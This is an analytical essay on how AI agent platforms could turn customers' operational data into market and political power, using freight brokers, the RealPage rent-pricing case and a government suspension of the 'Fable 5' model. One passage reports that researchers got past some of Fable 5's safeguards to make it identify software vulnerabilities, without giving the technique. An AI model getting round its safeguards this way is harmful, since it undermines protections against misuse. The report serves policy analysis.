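Structural separation would bar a company that hosts other firms' work from competing with them. Lina Khan, who later chaired the Federal Trade Commission, argued for it in *The Separation of Platforms and Commerce* (2019), noting that the United States had once imposed such limits on railways and banks. She argued that a platform which competes with its customers has a reason to discriminate against them and exploit their data, and that regulators struggle to detect either. Separation would remove that reason, so nobody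 would have to inspect every training run. A 2021 bill in the US House of Representatives would have applied structural separation to the largest platforms, but Congress didn't pass it.

The history of the telephone company AT&T gives some support for this. *Remarks by Chair Lina M. Khan at RemedyFest* compares the company's break-up in the 1980s with a 1956 settlement that left it whole but made it license its existing patents free of charge. The settlement also kept AT&T out of most other industries. Economists led by Martin Watzinger found that other companies, especially young and small ones, then built on its inventions, but only outside telephone equipment. In telephone equipment, where AT&T still competed with anyone who used its patents, sharing them seems to have done little. Because patents are public, this evidence is more relevant to the effect of facing a dominant competitor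 than to the misuse of data.

Critics think it is too early for remedies on this scale. The International Center for Law & Economics argued in 2024 that regulators were rushing into AI to avoid repeating supposed mistakes from an earlier era, while the technology was still changing unpredictably. *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry* (2026) argues that startups already compete successfully with companies that have far more user data, so pre-emptive remedies would solve a problem that doesn't exist. This is a reasonable point about building general models, but it applies less to records of how a particular trade works. Radsch takes the opposite view in *Layered Data Layered Power* (2026), arguing that regulators who assess dominance one market at a time overlook companies that combine data across many. An AI provider, for example, would have no share of the freight market until it entered.

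Under separation, buyers would also lose the benefits of competition from providers. In the earlier example of contract-review software, lawyers would pay £80 a month instead of £60. A regulator would also have to decide what counts as a competing business. A rule against owning law firms would be simple, but a general agent that reviews contracts already does some of a law firm's work.

India's experience shows how a company can get around a separation rule. From February 2019, India barred online marketplaces from hosting sellers in which they or their group companies held shares. Amazon cut its stake in the parent of Cloudtail, a large seller on its Indian site, from 49 to 24 per cent. Cloudtail no longer counted as part of Amazon's group and returned to the site. An AI provider barred from the freight business could likewise hold a minority stake in a brokerage, or it could sell a brokerage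 what it had learned from its customers. It could also raise the fish broker's fees without owning a brokerage.

### The cost of banning aggregate learning

Banning a provider from learning across customers would be the simplest way to stop it from exploiting pooled knowledge, but it would also prevent a lot of useful work. When agents fail at customs forms for 80 brokers, the provider can compare the failures, see that the fault is probably in its own software, and fix it for everyone. Under a ban, the provider would miss misuse that shows up only across several accounts, and the brokers would lose whatever their agents gain from pooled experience with rare problems, such as shipments of live lobsters.

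Article 6(2) avoids most of this by restricting what the data is used for instead of what the provider learns from it. Detecting misuse or fixing a fault isn't competing with anyone. But a single finding can serve several purposes. If the provider responds to the failed customs forms by making its agent very good at them, all 101 brokers benefit, while a small company that sells the brokers customs software may lose its business. Some respondents to the Commission's review wanted Article 6(2) to cover any use of business users' data to improve a gatekeeper's AI. The Commission's staff accepted only that it may apply when the gatekeeper uses the data to compete with those businesses in AI services.

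A rule could also impose a delay, like the "data patent" in *Insider Imitation*. Suppose a provider could use customers' records immediately for security and repairs, but had to wait a year before using them in a product that competes with those customers. At the rates of decay assumed earlier, only about 1 per cent of its information on empty lorries would still be current after a year, compared with 78 per cent of its knowledge of customs procedures. A year's delay would therefore protect the broker's local information quite well, but an insurer whose knowledge of back injuries stays useful for decades would need a much longer one.

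## From an advantage in a market to concentrated power

Delays and bans have drawbacks, so it matters whether they would prevent anything worse than ordinary competition. According to premise 6, the provider's advantage would amount to concentrated power, meaning power that others cannot effectively refuse, escape or resist. Most business advantages fall far short of this. A fishmonger may know better than anyone which boats land the best cod, but his customers can still go to another shop.

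### From knowing more to deciding more

The table shows how the freight platform could get from knowing more than others to having political power, and what it would need at each step.

| Kind of power | What it would mean in freight | What the provider needs to get there |
|---|---|---|
| Informational advantage | It knows how to price a chilled load better than brokers do | Useful records, and permission or willingness to learn from them |
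| Market power | It can raise brokers' fees and keep most of them as customers | Rivals with nothing as good to offer, or brokers who can't afford to move |
| Power over a sector | It can decide what shippers pay, or which brokers survive | Nearly all brokers depend on it, and newcomers can't manage without it |
| Political power | It can shape the laws that apply to it, or ignore them | Money or dependence that officials can't disregard, and no court, regulator or electorate able to stop it |

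An actor doesn't have to start at the top of the table. A government that knows nothing about freight can still close a port.

*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) offers a test for when market power becomes "private governance", where a company's terms and technical choices work much like public rules. Marciniak thinks the risk is greatest when people need the service to take part in economic or social life, the provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque, and nobody can get an effective review of them. The test is sensible, though Marciniak works at a physics institute and draws on other people's research instead of new data. The freight platform already comes close to meeting the conditions on opacity and review, because brokers can't see how the provider uses its labels and statistics, and disputes may go to private arbitration. Whether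 brokers need the platform and would struggle to replace it depends on how much of the trade runs on agents and how good the alternatives are.

### Charging each broker what it can bear

The simplest use of power over dependent firms is to take more of their profits. Marciniak argues that small firms that rely on a proprietary system can end up with licensing terms that reduce their profit margins, though he gives no figures.

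Suppose the provider wants to add a one-off surcharge when its 101 brokers renew their contracts. The brokers' costs of switching to a rival are spread evenly between nothing and £30,000, and a rival would charge only what the service costs to run. If the provider has to charge everyone the same, the most profitable surcharge is £15,000. About half the brokers leave, and it collects about £760,000 from the rest. If it can estimate each broker's switching cost and charge just under that, nobody leaves and it collects about £1.5 million.

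So knowing its customers doubles what the provider can take from them. For this, it only needs to know how deeply each broker has built its agents into the platform, not how the fish trade works. The brokers' costs of switching platforms also limit what it can take. This is market power, and it could be unpleasant for the brokers, but they would still decide which loads to carry and at what price. It would become power over the sector if the provider used its surcharges to choose which brokers stayed in business and the brokers it drove out had nowhere else to go.

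### RealPage and competing landlords

A company can influence prices across a sector without entering it, as the US government alleged in its case against RealPage, the largest American supplier of software that recommends rents for ordinary blocks of flats. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) describes how two of RealPage's pricing products, AIRM and YieldStar, worked. Landlords already used property-management software, such as RealPage's own OneSite, to collect rent, manage leases and track repairs. The pricing products took non-public data from this software, including rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and occupancy forecasts, and used competing landlords' data to recommend rents to each landlord.

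OneSite's role is similar to an agent platform's, since landlords did their work in it, which produced records. The government sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six property-management companies as defendants in January 2025. It alleged that the landlords had unlawfully agreed to share sensitive information and align their prices, and that special rules in the software tended to push rents above the competitive level. It also alleged that RealPage had monopolised the market for this software, because rivals couldn't compete with its pool of landlords' data unless they made similar agreements. This second allegation fits premise 4 as well as premise 6, because it is that pooled data protects the company that holds it.

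RealPage settled the federal case in November 2025, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. In RealPage's announcement, its lawyer denied any wrongdoing and complained of misinformation about how the software works. The settlement included no financial penalty (Baker McKenzie, 2025). WSOC-TV reports that a judge has since approved it and that North Carolina's separate case was still active. Among the landlords, Greystar settled with several states for $7 million, and LivCor agreed to pay the same amount to nine states (MLex, *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation*, 2026).

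The settlement treats running the software differently from training it. When the software recommends a rent, it can generally use only the landlord's own data and public information. For a building with less than two years of records, it may also use data from another owner's building, but only one in a different metropolitan area. When RealPage trains its models, it may use competing landlords' lease data if the data is at least 12 months old and doesn't come from an active lease. Its existing models may not distinguish between areas smaller than a state, and future models trained on sensitive data may not distinguish between areas smaller than the country. RealPage also may not make it harder for landlords to reject its recommendations, and a monitor will check its compliance for at least three years.

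#### How a shared price could work in freight

Suppose each broker arranges 100 chilled loads a month and makes £100 on each, for a total of £10,000. A broker that raises its price by £10 on its own loses 20 loads to competitors and makes only £8,800. If all 101 brokers raise their prices together, shippers can't find a cheaper broker, so each broker loses only two loads and makes £10,780. Together, shippers pay almost £100,000 a month more for the loads they still send. A pricing agent with access to only one broker's records would advise against the increase. If the same agent advises all 101 brokers and predicts that the others will follow, it has a reason to recommend the increase.

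The provider would need current prices and a good estimate of how shippers respond to them, but it wouldn't need to know what makes the best broker good. Pooling brokers' data is well suited to finding what is common across a trade. The provider also wouldn't need to act against the brokers, who are its customers, because they would make more money. A ban on using brokers' data to compete with them, such as Article 6(2) of the Digital Markets Act, wouldn't protect the shippers. Neither would a contract requiring the brokers' consent, since they might gladly give it.

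How much power this gives the provider depends partly on whether newcomers can undercut the shared price. North Carolina's attorney general alleged that landlords used RealPage to price about a third of the one- and two-bedroom flats in the Charlotte, Raleigh and Durham areas. Building more flats there takes years, and tenants can't put off renting until then. In freight, by contrast, a dispatcher with a phone and a few loyal hauliers could start a brokerage fairly quickly and charge £5 less. Coordination through a shared agent is therefore a bigger threat in sectors that are hard to enter, such as insurance.

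### The withdrawal of Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered the company to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Its other models stayed available.

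Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter cited national security but gave no specific details of the concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic tested several weaker models and found that they could identify the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic still trained a new classifier to block the technique, though the classifier also blocks harmless requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

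The episode shows how suddenly customers can lose a model, but the loss seems to have done little damage to at least one group of programmers. In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) followed 297 developers who used Fable 5 during its first three days and compared them with 8,908 who used Anthropic's older Opus 4.8 and never used Fable 5. She measured success as the share of proposed code changes that became part of the project within seven days. During the suspension, about three quarters of the Fable 5 users' changes named Opus 4.8. Their success rate was only 1.4 percentage points higher when they had access to Fable 5 than when they didn't, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.4 points lower to 4.3 points higher.

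This measure would miss some kinds of harm. In a sample of the changes, the developers themselves had approved 95 per cent of those that went into a project. More than nine in ten changes succeeded even before Fable 5 came out, so a better model could raise the rate only slightly. The developers also had only three days to start depending on Fable 5. Most importantly, they lost one model but kept the rest of the service. A broker cut off from its whole agent platform would also lose its memory and traces, unless it had copies, and someone would have to book the lorries by hand.

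#### A government's power over a provider

Customers had no say in the suspension. A fish broker in Aberdeen lost Fable 5 because of a disagreement between an American company and the American government, and British law gave it no way to get the model back. This was concentrated power in that narrow sense, although the broker could switch to other models. The power did not depend on Anthropic or the government knowing how the broker's business worked.

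Anthropic didn't have the final say either. Cybersecurity News (2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted the controls partly because of Anthropic's promises, and reserved the right to reimpose them if Anthropic broke those promises or circumstances changed. Anthropic promised to give the government early access to important new models, share information about safeguards quickly, and set aside significant computing capacity for government testing. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, points out that the possibility of another shutdown could interfere with Anthropic's plans to go public.

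State control can therefore limit a provider's power, but it can also put that power in the hands of whoever controls the state. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but objected that this order didn't follow a transparent statutory process. Anthropic has an interest in making it harder for the government to withdraw its products. But customers also need a transparent statutory process, because they are even less able than Anthropic to negotiate with the Commerce Department.

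### When know-how stops being scarce

A dispatcher has bargaining power because the broker would struggle without what she knows. If an agent learns most of it, she could lose that power even if no provider opens a brokerage or cuts anyone off. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, make a related argument about who makes decisions in an organisation. They argue that AI weakens Hayek's case against central planning by making local knowledge transferable and by letting central decision-makers process far more of it.

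Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, as in a chain with two cafés. Contracts can't cover everything, so how hard each manager works to improve her café depends on what she could get if negotiations with headquarters broke down. A manager who owns her café would get more, so she has more reason to learn what the neighbourhood likes to eat.

Two numbers determine the result. The first, α, is the share of the value of her extra effort that a manager could realise on her own, using only her own café. The second, λ, is the factor by which that value increases when headquarters directs both cafés together. If a manager owns her café, her reward for extra effort includes a term proportional to 1/6 + α/2. If headquarters owns both cafés, that term becomes λ/6, and the other part of her reward is the same in both cases. Her incentive is therefore stronger under central ownership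 if λ/6 is larger than 1/6 + α/2, or

λ > 1 + 3α

Headquarters also has more reason to invest when it owns the cafés, so this condition is enough to make central ownership more productive. If α is 0.2, coordination has to make a manager's effort at least 1.6 times as valuable.

This condition doesn't apply while only the manager can hold her local knowledge. Headquarters can't use a café without that knowledge, so owning the second café doesn't help it in dealing with the first manager, and the managers should own the cafés. The condition applies again once AI has put the knowledge into a form that headquarters can own.

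Headquarters may still be unable to process everything it knows. With N branches, of which it can handle only K, the condition becomes

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With 100 branches and an α of 0.2, coordination has to make effort about six times as valuable if headquarters can handle only 20 branches, but 1.2 times as valuable if AI lets it handle all 100.

Some companies centralised decisions in this way long before current AI. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, what to bake and when to hand out free samples. Co-founder Debbi Fields said, "We have removed the decision-making process from the store level." Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also report that the four largest US retailers' share of sales grew from under 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent. This fits their theory, but big chains also grew for other reasons, and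 the figures are weak evidence of what agents will do.

#### From a headquarters to a platform

The model describes a headquarters and its own managers, and applying it to an agent platform raises several problems. It assumes that the parties agree at the start on the ownership arrangement that makes their total gain largest. A provider and 101 brokers have made no such agreement. If central control were more productive, the provider could offer to buy the brokers out, and they could refuse or ask for a good price. Brokers are harmed when the provider gets the knowledge without buying their businesses.

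In the model, each piece of knowledge also has a single owner. But a dispatcher still has her know-how after an agent learns it. She can take it to another broker, although it is worth less there if that broker's agent has learned the same things. Headquarters also needs the café as well as the knowledge. Similarly, a provider with every trace would still lack the hauliers' trust and the shippers' contracts.

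Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that AI could just as well move power away from the centre. A franchise's headquarters has its own tacit knowledge, such as how to run marketing and supply chains, while the franchise manual already covers many local decisions. If AI makes headquarters' knowledge available to everyone, a café manager could open her own business. A dispatcher with a good agent to handle accounts, customs and marketing might leave the broker and start a rival. Goldfarb also expects competition between several models to limit the developers' power. His argument depends on AI spreading widely on reasonable terms, so it is weakest where customers can't change platforms.

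Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that people may keep an advantage in rare cases, and that law or public preference may keep some decisions local. They also describe their evidence as early. In slides for a September 2025 workshop, Hitzig and Brynjolfsson (2025) list both Harvard and OpenAI, a provider, as Hitzig's affiliations. The paper's conclusion is unflattering to AI companies, so this connection doesn't seem to have shaped it much.

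#### Who gains what the dispatcher loses

Suppose an ordinary dispatcher earns £30,000 a year, and the fish broker would lose £60,000 a year by replacing its best dispatcher with an ordinary one. Other brokers would pay her only £30,000, because her knowledge is mostly about this broker's hauliers. She and the broker split the £60,000 equally, so she earns £30,000 on top of the ordinary wage, or £60,000 in total. If an agent then learns nine tenths of what makes her valuable, losing her would cost the broker only £6,000 a year, and her pay would fall to £33,000.

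The dispatcher loses £27,000 a year, and at first the broker gains it. If only one provider has an agent this good, it can raise its fee and take most of the gain. If several providers do, they compete for the broker's business and the broker keeps it. If all 101 brokers save money in the same way, competition may force them to pass the savings on to shippers. The loss may matter just as much to the dispatcher whoever ends up with the money, but it contributes to concentrated power only if there is too little competition among providers or brokers.

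Customers could also gradually lose their own expertise. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar model a community in which people who learn to handle their own situations also add a little to what everyone knows. Recommendations from agents give them less reason to make that effort, which leaves the community with less shared knowledge. A broker whose new dispatchers only ever approve the agent's suggestions may find in ten years that nobody there could run the business without it. The model is about incentives to learn, not bargaining power, but a firm in that position would have a hard time threatening to leave its provider.

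### People's leverage over institutions

*The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 series of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, applies a similar mechanism to whole societies by comparing advanced AI with oil. Governments that live off oil often invest little in their citizens, because their income doesn't depend on citizens' work. Drago and Laine argue that if AI does most of the work, companies and states will get their income from AI and have less reason to invest in people. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention the essays among several "more casual and speculative explorations" of how AI could centralise power.

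*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people to work, pay taxes, fight and take part. As AI replaces people in these roles, institutions could drift away from what people want, even if no AI system seizes power and nobody plans it. Losing influence in one area could also weaken people's influence in the others, for instance if companies that no longer need workers use their wealth to shape laws.

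Both works and the argument about the dispatcher share a step, in which people lose leverage when others stop needing what they can do. But neither work's argument depends on an agent platform taking anyone's operational knowledge. Employers would stop needing dispatchers just as surely if AI had learned the job from textbooks and paid experts, or if 20 providers offered that AI instead of one. Rules about customers' data would therefore do little to prevent either outcome.

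The comparison with oil also has limits. Norway has a lot of oil and still looks after its citizens, so the outcome depends partly on the institutions a country already has. People who lose their bargaining power at work can still vote, organise and own shares. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that those forms of influence may weaken too. That is possible, but it is a much larger claim than premise 6, and evidence about freight brokers or landlords can't settle it.

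### Measuring concentration in 2026

Economists often measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of companies' percentage market shares. A market with one company scores 10,000, and one with ten equal companies scores 1,000. For the primary agent platforms that firms named in VentureBeat's August 2026 survey, the index is between about 1,770 and 2,800, depending on how the answers other than OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are split. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market that scores above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

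By this measure, agent platforms are about as concentrated as markets that worry competition regulators, though far from a monopoly. But the survey's respondents chose to take part, and it counted firms rather than how much they spent.

Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, studied connections between organisations instead of market shares. They began with 36 large model providers and used automated searches to collect more than 13,000 public documents. They then used a language model to extract who supplies, funds, owns, regulates or works with whom, which produced a network of about 9,700 organisations. The network can show where many organisations rely on the same supplier, which market shares for a single product would miss, but not how badly they would suffer without that supplier. It also omits private deals, and its coverage is densest around the large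 model providers because the searches started from them.

Having several models to choose from may hide such a shared dependency from a broker. Marciniak points out that competing models can run on the same cloud or the same company's chips. An outage or a government order at that level could affect all of them.

None of these figures measures how much of freight broking depends on one platform. To find out, researchers would need to know what share of brokers' bookings runs through each platform, and how long the brokers could keep lorries moving without it. A platform with 15 per cent of all business customers might have 90 per cent of freight brokers, and it would matter far more to a haulier than a larger platform that no brokers used.

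### How much customers' knowledge adds

Computing power and capital can produce a feedback loop much like the one Dinneen and Vagle describe. In Marciniak's version, more computing power gives a company better models, better models attract more customers, and those customers' payments buy more computing power. The company could get further ahead every year without looking at any traces.

Money also matters more than freight knowledge for political power. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig explain that concentrated industries can lobby more effectively, and that companies whose AI systems shape searches and summaries can influence public debate. Lobbying takes money, and influencing debate takes a large audience. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, according to Bove, so the £1.5 million surcharge on our 101 brokers would make no difference to its influence in Washington.

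Customers' knowledge adds the most to a provider's power when it is current, private and drawn from many competitors, as in the RealPage case. A company with better chips but no access to landlords' leases could not have made the same recommendations. In the surcharge example, knowing each customer's setup doubled what the provider collected, but the provider already had some power over brokers because switching providers was expensive.

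Governments could also use records of how firms work. A state that can order a provider to withdraw a model might also order it to hand over traces. The state could then learn which companies trade with each other, at what prices, and which would suffer most if they lost their agents. In the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic's promises included reporting malicious use of the models, which requires some monitoring of customers but reveals far less than handing over their business records. A government would find it harder to get records that customers encrypt with their own keys, because it would have to go to each customer.

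We could learn more about how much customers' knowledge matters by comparing trades. If a provider leads because of its computing power and capital, its agents should improve about as quickly in freight as in trades where it has few customers. If it leads because of its customers' knowledge, its agents should improve fastest in the trades where it hosts the most firms, particularly on problems that public text and hired experts don't cover.
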